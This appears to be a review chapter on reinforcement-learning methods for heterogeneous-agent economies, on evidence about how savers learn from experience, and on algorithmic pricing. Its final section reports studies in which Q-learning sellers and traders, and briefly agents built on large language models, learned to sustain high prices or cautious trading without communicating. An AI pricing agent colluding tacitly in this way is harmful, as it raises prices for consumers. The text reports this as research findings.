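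For a given path of prices and shocks, this gives the exact expected utility of the policy and the exact effect of changing any entry of the table. The only randomness left comes from the 128 draws of economy-wide shocks. Prices depend on the histogram of the actual population, not on the test group.

#### Treating prices as given

Step 4 has to ignore that prices depend on the policy. Suppose many identical farmers each grow an amount x at a cost of x²/2, and the price is 12 minus average output. A farmer who takes the price as given gains from growing more as long as the price exceeds x, so output settles at 6. Each farmer then earns 6 × 6 − 18 = 18.

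If the program let the gradient pass through the price, it would maximise (12 − x)x − x²/2 and settle at an output of 4, where each farmer earns 24. This is the policy a cartel would choose, and at the resulting price of 8 any single farmer would do better by growing more. Programmers avoid this outcome with an instruction called a stop-gradient, which makes the program treat the simulated prices as fixed numbers when it calculates how to change the policy.

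### Speed and accuracy

The Huggett economy with economy-wide shocks has been hard to solve numerically. According to Yang and colleagues, the organisers of a well-known comparison of numerical methods, published in 2010, first asked participants to solve both this economy and the Krusell-Smith economy, but dropped the Huggett economy after no team solved it.

The third test economy is a heterogeneous agent New Keynesian (HANK) model, in which changing prices is costly for firms and a central bank sets the interest rate. How much a firm raises its price today depends on the inflation it expects, so the usual methods guess a rule for expected inflation, simulate, revise the rule and repeat. Yang and colleagues avoid this separate forecasting rule by giving firms a policy table for inflation and training it together with the households' table. They do simplify the firm's problem by discounting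 profits at a constant rate instead of the market interest rate.

The table gives average times in seconds over ten runs on one graphics processor. The December figures come from the first version of the paper by Yang and colleagues.

| Economy | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Krusell-Smith | 57 | 37 |
| Huggett with economy-wide shocks | 75 | 46 |
| HANK | 200 | 246 |
| Huggett household facing a given interest-rate process | 39 | 25 |

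The HANK model takes longer in the newer version because training needed about 708 updates instead of 497. In summer 2026, Yang and colleagues added an economy in which households divide their savings between capital and bonds. It takes 84 seconds to solve. The Krusell-Smith model takes about as long as it does with other fast methods, so the method saves time mainly in economies where market clearing is difficult. In the Huggett economy, finding the equilibrium takes less than twice as long as solving one household's problem for given interest rates, because the program needs no outer loop to revise a forecasting rule.

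#### Comparisons with known solutions

To check the optimiser, Yang and colleagues gave Huggett households an interest rate that follows a known Markov process, a case that standard dynamic programming solves reliably. The two methods produced almost identical consumption rules. But the current rate is a Markov state in this test, so the test doesn't measure what households lose when it isn't.

Only the Krusell-Smith experiment included a comparison with a full rational-expectations equilibrium. The benchmark was DeepHAM, a method by Jiequn Han, Yucheng Yang and Weinan E in which neural networks take the wealth distribution into account. The economy with price-observing agents and the benchmark economy started from the same distribution and received the same shocks for 1,000 periods. Their paths of total consumption and capital were nearly indistinguishable.

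This agreement is unsurprising because current prices in the Krusell-Smith economy are very nearly a Markov state. The comparison also seems to have used a less volatile economy than the main experiments. The plot shows its capital stock staying between about 37 and 42, which is proportionally a much narrower range than the roughly 4 to 7 in the main Krusell-Smith simulations.

In the main simulations, total consumption can differ by about 20 percent between periods with the same productivity, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that the distribution matters. But differences in average capital alone could explain much of this gap. With their production function, raising capital from 4 to 7 increases output by about 22 percent, even if all households are identical.

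Yang and colleagues report an Euler equation error of 0.096 percent for the Huggett economy. The Euler equation holds when a household cannot gain by moving a little spending from one year to the next, and the error measures how far consumption is from satisfying it, here about one dollar in a thousand. In the HANK model, inflation falls when productivity rises, as theory predicts, but they have no rational-expectations solution to compare their result with.

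The number of simulated economies also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained the Huggett households ten times on 128 simulated paths each, the consumption rules were nearly the same every time. With only 8 paths, the rules varied much more, especially for rich households. Very few households hold more than about 10 units of wealth, so the simulations contain little information about how richer households should behave.

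### Adding last year's price

Yang and colleagues then let Huggett households base their decisions on last year's bond price as well as the current one, and solved the economy again. In one comparison, they fixed the current price at 0.973 and varied last year's between 0.963 and 0.983 (interest rates of 3.8 and 1.7 percent). The consumption rules were nearly identical to one another and to the rule that uses only the current price.

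The Krusell-Smith shortcut of tracking average wealth does not explain the result in this economy, because average wealth is always zero. But households also observe the economy-wide shock, so they can learn about the distribution from the current price. If the shock is the same in two years and the price differs, the distribution must have changed. The current price may be all the extra information they need.

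A household could also ignore last year's price because better forecasts of interest rates barely affect how much it should save. Suppose a household has 100 to spend over two years, a discount factor of 0.96 and the utility function that Yang and colleagues use (−1/c in each year). If the interest rate is 3 percent, it should spend 50.88 in the first year. If it wrongly expects 2 percent, it spends 50.76. This mistake lowers its lifetime utility by about as much as losing 60 cents of every $100,000 it has to spend.

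The experiment shows how households use last year's price but not how well that price forecasts the next one, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. The distinction may not matter for choosing a model of saving, but it matters a great deal for extending the result to other decisions.

### Remembering shared prices

Tables become impractical when households remember more than a price or two. If each past price can take 20 values, remembering one raises the Huggett table from 600,000 entries to 12 million, and remembering ten raises it to about 6 × 10¹⁸. The recurrent structural policy gradient of Wibault and colleagues replaces the table with a neural network that includes a gated recurrent unit, the kind of memory described earlier.

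The network keeps a memory vector of 64 numbers and updates it once per period from the prices that everyone sees, so all households share the same vector. Further layers combine it with a household's own wealth and income to choose an action. The simulation therefore still needs only one histogram, with 1,000 cells in this economy, and one memory vector. It does not have to track private histories, whose number grows exponentially.

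#### When private experience is informative

Wibault and colleagues assume that agents' private histories add no information about the economy. They consider this a useful approximation for many applications, but they give a counterexample in which it fails.

In a model economy, half of all workers are on the day shift and half on the night shift. There are two equally likely kinds of economy: in one, workers keep their shifts, and in the other, they all swap every year. Since half the workers are always on each shift, no public statistic reveals which kind it is. If naming the right kind earns a reward of 1, a worker who remembers last year's shift always earns it, while a worker who knows only the current shift and the public record earns it half the time.

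A milder version of this problem could arise in a recession. A household that has lost two jobs in a year has evidence about the labour market that prices may not yet reflect. This evidence matters less if prices respond quickly, as in the Krusell-Smith economy.

#### Exploitability

Wibault and colleagues judge policies by their exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain by switching to its best policy while everyone else keeps theirs:

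exploitability = best payoff against the others' policy − payoff from the others' policy

A Nash equilibrium has zero exploitability if the deviator has the same information as everyone else. In the farming example, an output of 4 gives every farmer 24, but one farmer who switched to 8 would earn 8 × 8 − 32 = 32, so the exploitability is 32 − 24 = 8. At an output of 6 the exploitability is zero but every farmer earns less, so a policy with higher exploitability can have higher earnings.

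Wibault and colleagues calculate the deviator's best response separately for each simulated sequence of shocks, so in effect it knows the shocks in advance, while the agents do not. This makes the scores of agents with and without memory comparable, but even the best policy for agents who see only part of the economy may have a score above zero. In the two-regime example, no agent that sees only interest rates can do better than one that remembers all of them, yet that agent would have an exploitability of 0.228 per quarter, its shortfall against an agent that sees the regime.

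#### Two games that need memory

In the Linear Quadratic game, agents move along a line of 100 positions for 30 periods and earn more when they are close together. A shock pushes the whole population about five positions per period in one direction for eight periods, and later pushes it the other way. Agents can move at most three positions per period, and they see only the population's average position. An average of 30 could occur while the shock is pushing everyone down or, later, while it is pushing them back up. The recent path of the average distinguishes the two cases.

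In the Beach Bar game, agents want to be near a bar that has a one-half probability of closing halfway through the 30 periods. An agent next to the bar when it closes loses 100 points, while an agent loses 1 point per period for each position it is away from an open bar. Agents see where the bar is, whether it is open and the average position of the population, but not the current period. An agent without memory cannot reliably tell when closing time is near, so it must either accept the risk or keep its distance throughout. Agents with memory can keep track of time, and they learned to step away just before the possible closure and return if the bar stayed open.

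In both games, the three methods without memory, including the memoryless version of the structural method, scored poorly. The recurrent version had the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in every environment.

#### An economy where memory barely changed the score

The third environment is a 128-period version of the Krusell-Smith economy. Households see the interest rate and the wage but not productivity, the distribution or the date. Here the structural method scored about equally well with and without memory. Wibault and colleagues think this is because prices already reveal most of the economy's state.

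The one difference in behaviour was that households with memory, unlike those without it, spent down their wealth near the end of the simulation, which raised interest rates and lowered wages. Wibault and colleagues therefore consider the equilibrium with memory more realistic.

The score barely reflects this difference. At this economy's discount factor of 0.95, the last ten periods together account for less than 0.1 percent of the weight in lifetime utility, so a household that fails to prepare for the end loses almost nothing. The event the households anticipated, the end of the simulation, also has no direct counterpart in an economy that continues indefinitely. Real households can benefit from anticipating a known date, such as retirement or the start of a tax cut announced for December. To measure the value of memory, an experiment would need an event of that kind, at a date that still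 has some weight in the household's utility.

#### No guarantee of convergence

Nobody has proved that the recurrent method converges to an equilibrium. Existing proofs for mean field games assume conditions such as full observability and monotonicity. Monotonicity means roughly that players prefer to avoid crowds, but the agents in the Linear Quadratic game seek them. One proof covers agents with shared observations, but only if they have no memory and there are no economy-wide shocks.

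Wibault and colleagues observed stable convergence in all their experiments, but they note that different runs may settle at different equilibria. Exploitability measures how close a policy is to some equilibrium, but it doesn't identify which one an actual population would reach.

### Learning with less knowledge

Wibault and colleagues also sort methods by how much the program knows about the economy.

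| Method | Household's own income changes | Economy-wide shocks |
|---|---|---|
| dynamic programming | averages over all possibilities | averages over all possibilities |
| structural methods | average over all possibilities | simulates |
| ordinary reinforcement learning | simulates | simulates |

Dynamic programming gives exact values but requires solving the Master equation. Ordinary reinforcement learning can work when nobody knows the household's own probabilities, but its estimates are noisier. In the three environments, the structural methods approached their final scores about ten times faster than the ordinary ones. Wibault and colleagues tried 3 settings for each structural method and 81 or 243 for the others, so more careful tuning does not explain this advantage.

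The methods without structural knowledge included proximal policy optimisation, with and without recurrent memory, and a method related to Q-learning designed for mean field games. The recurrent version learned to leave the bar in time, so an agent can learn to use memory without knowing its own transition probabilities. It took longer to train than the memoryless version.

A bad score need not mean that agents lack information. The relative of Q-learning did badly in the Krusell-Smith economy, even though prices there reveal nearly everything. Wibault and colleagues suspect that this was because it treated the possible shares of income and wealth to consume as unrelated options, ignoring that consuming 50 percent is close to consuming 55 percent. In a separate test, a policy that treated consumption shares as unrelated settled on a worse solution than one that took their order into account.

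Multi-agent reinforcement learning simulates a limited number of separate households. As Yang and colleagues report, Federico Gabriele, Aldo Glielmo and Marco Taboga used several such algorithms in 2025 to solve the Krusell-Smith economy, with populations of, for example, 529 households. In a population this small, individual luck does not average out completely, so learners see price movements that would vanish in a large economy. With the income risk that Yang and colleagues assume, one household's income has a standard deviation of about 25 percent, so the average of 529 independent incomes still has a standard deviation of about 1 percent, compared with 3 percent for a new productivity shock in their Krusell-Smith economy.

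Each of the 529 households also affects prices slightly, so it is only approximately a price-taker. This is a drawback for solving the standard model but could be an advantage for studying markets with a few hundred participants.

### Do current prices suffice in general?

The experiments show that households in some model economies lose little by ignoring past prices. This result may not hold in other economies, because the ones tested share features that favour it.

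The model economies in these experiments are calm. In the plotted Huggett simulations, the interest rate stays between about 1.3 and 3.4 percent, and economy-wide income moves by only a few percent. Yang and colleagues list large crises, booms and busts as the next application of their method. Moll's prototype of a crisis economy, which occasionally switches between a good and a bad condition, would be a harder test, because a household might need to recognise from past prices that a switch is under way.

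Moll (2026), in *New Frontiers in Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, argues that the lack of a general and efficient solution method still holds back research on crises. He also cites work by Javier Bianchi and Greg Kaplan that finds substantial non-linearities in heterogeneous-agent models even for small shocks. When responses are non-linear, the number of households close to their borrowing limit matters more, and an average does not show that number. This makes it more likely that current prices give agents too little information, but does not prove it, since prices also respond to the number of such households.

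The decision in the test economies is also forgiving. Saving reacts weakly to forecasts of the interest rate, as the two-year example showed, whereas choosing between stocks and bonds reacts strongly. By a standard approximate formula, the best share of wealth to hold in stocks is

expected return above bonds / (risk aversion × variance of the return)

With a risk aversion of 2 and a standard deviation of 15 percent, an error of one percentage point in the expected return changes the share of wealth held in stocks by 22 percentage points. This is equivalent to losing about 0.11 percent of wealth a year, or $111 on $100,000, which is nearly 200 times the loss from the same error in the saving example. Yang and colleagues have solved economies with stocks and bonds, but they report the lagged-price test only for the economy with a single bond. Forecasts also matter directly for the two-regime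 investor, whose earnings rose by more than a fifth from remembering one more interest rate.

A test that adds only one lagged price can miss the benefit of a longer memory. In the farming economy where shortages return after two years, one lag would not improve the forecast, although the price from two years ago improves it greatly. The recurrent network avoids this problem because it can use the whole price history, but Wibault and colleagues tested it only in a version of Krusell and Smith's economy.

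A more informative experiment would train households with and without memory in an economy where there is a specific reason to expect current prices alone to be a poor guide to future ones. Candidates include Gordon's overlapping-generations economy, in which no small set of variables forecasts prices accurately, and an economy where the government announces taxes well in advance. The researcher could compare the households' lifetime utility, giving the better-informed household only the full price history. If that household also knew future shocks, the comparison would combine the value of memory with the value of information that past prices don't contain.

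## How far these methods describe people and trading programs

Unlike real households, the simulated households in the last section learn from thousands of years of experience. How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for.

| Purpose | Who learns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| computing an equilibrium | the economist's program | households in the solution could do better with another policy |
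| modelling people | the household | real savers and investors behave differently |
| analysing software | a pricing or trading program | the programs that firms run learn differently or face different rivals |

Moll says that in his work on structural reinforcement learning, the economist does the learning, not the households in the model. The method can therefore use any amount of simulated data, and each update of the Huggett policy uses 21,760 simulated years. Evidence about human behaviour has no bearing on whether the answer is an equilibrium, but it matters for the separate claim that people learn somewhat like this.

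### Savers who repeat what paid off

Neuroscientists have linked dopamine release to the reward prediction error, the gap between the target and the old estimate in a learning rule such as Q-learning. In laboratory games, simple reinforcement rules often predict choices better than Bayesian models do. Gary Charness and Dan Levin tested cases in 2003 where the two conflicted, and some of their subjects repeated a choice that had just been rewarded even though Bayes' rule favoured the other one.

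James Choi, David Laibson, Brigitte Madrian and Andrew Metrick studied the real savings decisions of American employees with 401(k) plans, which are retirement accounts offered through an employer. The *Internet Appendix to "Reinforcement Learning and Savings Behavior"* relates the change in each person's contribution rate in 1999 and 2000 to the average and variance of returns in that person's own account, along with the capital gain, salary and years of service. Employees whose accounts had done well, with high or steady returns, raised their saving more than others. A person's past return does little to predict what the same funds will earn next year, so a rational saver should barely react to it.

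Çitçi, Yanıkkaya and Dede (2025), in *Do Savers Learn from Experience*, looked for the same pattern in Turkey's voluntary pension system. They used administrative records from 2009 to 2016 for people who contributed in all eight years, about 783,000 yearly observations. When a saver's average monthly return was one percentage point higher, contributions were about 22 percent higher in the same year and 11 percent higher the year after. The regressions control for age, education, pension company and the mix of funds.

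A difference of one point a month is nearly twice the standard deviation of 0.57. A difference of one standard deviation goes with contributions about 13 percent higher, or roughly 350 lira on an average of 2,753. The paper's introduction gives 936 lira, which does not fit its coefficients. The larger coefficient also comes from comparing returns and contributions in the same calendar year, so some of the contributions came before the returns meant to explain them. The 11 percent figure avoids this problem and is the better evidence.

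Çitçi and colleagues divide the first effect by the sum of the two and get a learning weight of 0.66. An effect that halves in a year corresponds to a constant step size of about one half. If the effect kept halving each year, a return from five years ago would have only 3 percent of its original influence. The regression includes only two years of returns, so we can't tell from it whether the halving continues.

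### Experience that lasts for decades

In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found that people had much longer memories. Using American surveys of household finances from 1960 to 2007, they calculated the stock returns each household had lived through, giving recent years more weight. People who had experienced low returns were less willing to take financial risk and less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks held a smaller share of their liquid assets in them. The comparison controls for age and survey year, so it relies on differences between generations in the returns they had experienced. The effect of early experiences fades very slowly, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's digest, *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009).

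Suppose the weight a person gives each year falls in a straight line from the present back to birth. The weighted average then follows the usual learning rule, with a step size of 2/(n + 1) at age n. If inflation is 5 points above what their experience suggests, a 25-year-old raises the average by 0.38 points and a 65-year-old by 0.15. Malmendier and Nagel found this pattern in 57 years of survey data on inflation expectations, with the young reacting more strongly than the old. Because new generations keep replacing old ones, beliefs keep shifting and continue to differ between generations.

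Under these weights, when a person is 65, a crash at age 25 still counts for more than a third as much as the latest year. With a step size of one half, its weight would have fallen almost to zero decades earlier. The two bodies of evidence may differ because they concern different decisions, and a monthly contribution is easier to adjust than an attitude to risk. Still, a model with a single forgetting rate would have trouble fitting both.

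Neither finding shows that people learn the values of actions directly, as Q-learning does. People with poor experience were also more pessimistic about future stock returns, as one would expect if experience changes forecasts and forecasts then guide decisions. Least-squares learning with a fading memory would produce the same pattern.

### Forecasts and habits in one investor

*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) describes a model by Nicholas Barberis and Lawrence Jin in which investors use both model-free and model-based learning. The model-free part, a variant of Q-learning, estimates the value of each choice from its results. The model-based part learns the probabilities of different returns and calculates the value of each choice from them.

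Suppose an investor can put nothing, half or everything into stocks, and expects 6 percent from stocks and 1 percent from bonds. An investor who ignores risk values the three choices at 1, 3.5 and 6 percent and puts everything in stocks, which then lose 24 percent. With a step size of 0.1, both model-free and model-based learning lower the value of holding only stocks to 3 percent. A model-free learner still values the half-and-half portfolio at 3.5 percent, because it did not try that portfolio, so it moves half its money out of stocks. A model-based learner now expects 3 percent from stocks, which lowers the value of half-and-half to 2 percent, so it keeps everything in stocks.

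The two methods also differ for investors who stayed out of the market. A model-free investor who held only bonds learns nothing from a crash, while a model-based one becomes more pessimistic. If survey answers come from the model-based forecasts and portfolios come partly from the model-free values, what people say about stocks can differ from what they own. Barberis and Jin use this to explain why investors' stated beliefs are only loosely related to their holdings.

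### Unemployment and spending

Kaplowitz applies Q-learning to consumption, aiming to explain two findings. Peter Ganong and colleagues found that during the Covid recession, unemployed Americans who had previously held little cash spent 53 cents of each extra dollar of benefits, while those who had held more spent 29 cents. This is a puzzle because the benefits were generous enough that neither group was short of cash at the time. Malmendier and Shen found that people who have experienced more unemployment consume less than others with the same income and wealth.

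Kaplowitz's households know their budget and preferences but not the probability of losing their job. Each household has a neural network that estimates the value of entering the next quarter with a given amount of savings. The network starts at the rational solution, and one Q-learning step adjusts it each quarter. Losing a job is a bad surprise, so the step lowers the estimated value, mostly near the household's current savings because a change in the network's weights affects nearby inputs most. The estimated value then rises more steeply with savings, which makes saving more attractive, and the curve bends more, which makes the household spend more of a windfall.

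One of Kaplowitz's simplified examples shows the size of the two effects. The estimated value of savings a is g₁a + g₂a² plus a constant, utility is logarithmic, the discount factor is 0.96 and savings earn 3 percent. With g₁ = 1 and g₂ = −0.02, a household with wealth of 4 and income of 1 consumes 1.23 and would spend about 5.5 cents of an extra dollar. With coefficients of 1.3 and −0.05, it consumes 1.15 and would spend 11 cents. Pessimism alone had a different result. When Kaplowitz gave households exaggerated probabilities of unemployment and let them plan perfectly, they consumed less but also spent less of a windfall.

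| Spending out of an extra dollar of benefits | Previously little cash | Previously more cash |
|---|---|---|
| data from the Covid recession | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| learning households | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| rational households, simple model | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The match is close, but it depends on when the households are sorted by wealth. These figures come from sorting 50 simulated households on the first day, when all of them still follow the rational solution. If they are sorted after 15 quarters or more, the gap between the groups falls below 0.06 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Real households had been learning for decades before Ganong and colleagues sorted them, so the later sorting seems the fairer comparison. The simulated effect of past unemployment on consumption has the right sign but is only about a seventh of Malmendier and Shen's estimate, although the two estimates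 use data of different frequencies.

The households in this model see everything they need, because current wealth and income are a Markov state for their problem. But their past still affects their choices through what they have learned, which is stored in their network's weights. A histogram of wealth and income is therefore not enough to simulate the economy. The state must also include every household's weights, nearly 7,000 numbers each in a network of Kaplowitz's size. *An Economy of Neural Networks* (2021) takes this approach, with savers whose rules depend on both their shocks and their own earlier choices. The added realism removes much of the simplicity that made learning attractive as an alternative to the Master equation.

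### How long a household would need

Suppose a learner in the two-regime economy starts knowing nothing, invests in a random half of all quarters, sees each payoff immediately and keeps a separate average payoff for each recent pattern of rates. The table shows how many years it needs before the chance of getting the sign of an average wrong drops to 5 percent. The calculation allows for the persistence of regimes, which makes neighbouring quarters similar and so less informative. The last column is for a learner that can work out what investing would have paid in the quarters when it held.

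| Recent rates | Average payoff from investing | Years needed, investing half the time | Years needed, seeing every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.40 | 55 | 45 |
| low, high | −0.25 | 400 | 260 |
| high, low, high | 0.26 | 500 | 300 |

A working life of forty years contains about eight full cycles of strong and weak quarters, and each cycle is in effect one lesson. At that pace, a person could just about learn in a lifetime to invest when the rate is high. Learning that previous rates matter too would take centuries, even though using three rates works nearly as well as having an unlimited memory in this economy.

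Q-learning with a step size of 1/n is even slower at learning the level of future payoffs. With a single table entry and a discount factor of 0.95, the nth update shrinks the remaining error by a factor of 1 − 0.05/n, so each halving of the error multiplies the total number of updates needed by about a million. Larger steps avoid this but leave more noise in the estimates.

*Learning from zero* (Shi, 2022) assumes the least knowledge. Its household knows neither how the economy works nor its own preferences, and it finds out what it likes by trying things. In the paper's textbook growth model, the rational rule is to save a fixed share of output. The household approaches that rule but never quite reaches it, because it never stops experimenting. Experimenting helps when the income process changes, because a household that still tries alternatives notices that its old rule no longer works.

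Real people start out knowing that a job loss lowers income and that debts have to be repaid, and they hear about recessions from parents, newspapers and banks. Someone who already believes that good and bad times alternate has far fewer numbers to estimate. Kaplowitz's households cannot learn from one another, and the learner in the table could not learn from others either.

Surveys also suggest that people generalise more than a table does. Moll cites evidence that people who are refused credit become gloomier about inflation, unemployment and stock prices as well as credit, whereas a table would change only the entry for borrowing. He adds that people often overlook how everyone else's reactions feed back into prices, so they understand only part of the economy's structure.

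Disagreement is harder for the simplest models to explain. Survey respondents hold widely different views about the same future, but simulated households that share one policy and one set of simulated prices all have the same expectations. Some of the disagreement in surveys is noise, because people who are unsure tend to report probabilities closer to 50 percent than the true ones and so appear to overestimate the chance of unlikely events. Learning from experience would produce the rest without any special assumption, but it would add the complexity described above.

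Yang and colleagues list three changes that would bring their method closer to a theory of human expectations. Agents would have to update continuously as they live and give some personal experiences extra weight, and they might need a model of how prices move. Each change would probably slow the algorithm down.

### Sellers who watch each other

Some firms let programs set their prices. A program that adjusts its price based on what has earned the most is literally a reinforcement learner, and its rivals' strategies are a hidden part of its environment.

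Memory can help competing sellers keep prices high, a role it does not have for price-taking households. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every week. Both earn 10 if both charge the high price and 5 if both charge the low one, while a seller that undercuts the other earns 14 and leaves its rival with 2. Without memory, each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. With a memory of one week, both can follow the rule "charge the low price for a week if our prices differed last week, and otherwise charge the high one". At a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting now earns 14 + 0.95 × 5 = 18.75 over two weeks, while keeping to the rule earns 19.5, so the high price is stable even though the sellers never communicate.

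Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs can find such rules by themselves. Each of their two programs saw both sellers' prices from the previous period and chose among 15 prices, so its table had 225 states. Profits typically ended 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and the two then raised their prices back up together.

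In many markets a seller cannot see what its rivals charge or produce. Suppose the sellers in the example see only whether the week was poor. A poor week happens by chance 10 percent of the time when both charge the high price, and 90 percent of the time when one undercuts. A one-week price war after each poor week no longer deters undercutting, because undercutting yields a discounted profit of 191.9 and keeping to the rule yields 191.3. A two-week war does deter it, since undercutting then yields 182.1 and keeping to the rule yields 184.4. But wars now break out even when nobody has cheated, and average profit falls from 10 to about 9.2. The sellers also need a longer memory, to know whether they are in the first or second week of a war.

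Calvano and his co-authors tested this case in 2021. Their programs chose how much to produce and saw the market price, which also moved with random swings in demand. Given enough time, they still learned to keep prices above the competitive level, though the hidden information made cooperation more costly. When the price was low, whether because a rival had produced more or because demand was weak, a price war followed that was fierce at first and then died down.

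### Traders who give up too soon

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji ran a similar experiment with trading programs. Several Q-learning traders know what an asset is worth and decide how much of it to buy or sell. They see prices but not one another's orders, and prices also move with the trades of less informed investors. Aggressive orders push the price towards the asset's true value and reduce everyone's profit. The programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition, and prices reflected less of what they knew.

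Dou, Goldstein and Ji find that the traders can reach this outcome in two ways. When prices contain little noise, the traders learn to punish each other with something like the sellers' price wars. When prices are very noisy, punishment can't work because nobody can tell who caused a price movement, but the traders become cautious anyway through a flaw in how they learn.

A simplified program with only two kinds of order shows how this can happen.

 

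An aggressive order earns 5 or loses 3 with equal probability, for an average gain of 1, and a cautious order always earns 0.8. A program with a step size of 0.25 starts with the correct estimates and usually picks the order with the higher estimate. If its first aggressive order loses, the estimate for aggressive orders drops from 1 to 0, and the program turns cautious. If the first order wins and the second loses, the estimate rises to 2 and then falls to 0.75, which also makes the program cautious. It then rarely tries an aggressive order again, so the low estimate goes uncorrected. An estimate that is too high does get corrected, because the program keeps trading aggressively and sees more results. When every trader underestimates aggressive orders in this way, they all profit from the caution without having to punish one another.

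### Training time and unfamiliar rivals

The sellers in the 2020 experiment needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle on a strategy, and they charged many random prices along the way. That would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, and about 19 months for one that changes them every minute. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but then the result depends on whether the simulated rivals resemble the real ones. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found in 2022 that the high prices tended to break down when programs faced rivals they had not trained with.

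How a program learns also affects the prices it sets. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared programs that update their estimate only for the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. The second kind ended much closer to competitive prices because each program could calculate immediately that undercutting was profitable. This kind of knowledge speeds up learning for a price-taking household, and among these sellers it makes competition stronger.

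The need for long training may also come more from Q-learning than from pricing software in general. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on large language models quickly reached high prices without any training in the game, and that small changes in their instructions shifted the outcome.

Evidence from real markets is thinner. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available, using sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted it. In places with two competing stations, margins rose only where both had adopted it. The researchers had no data on what the software remembered or how it learned, so they could not distinguish a learned price war from a simpler rule that follows the neighbour's price.
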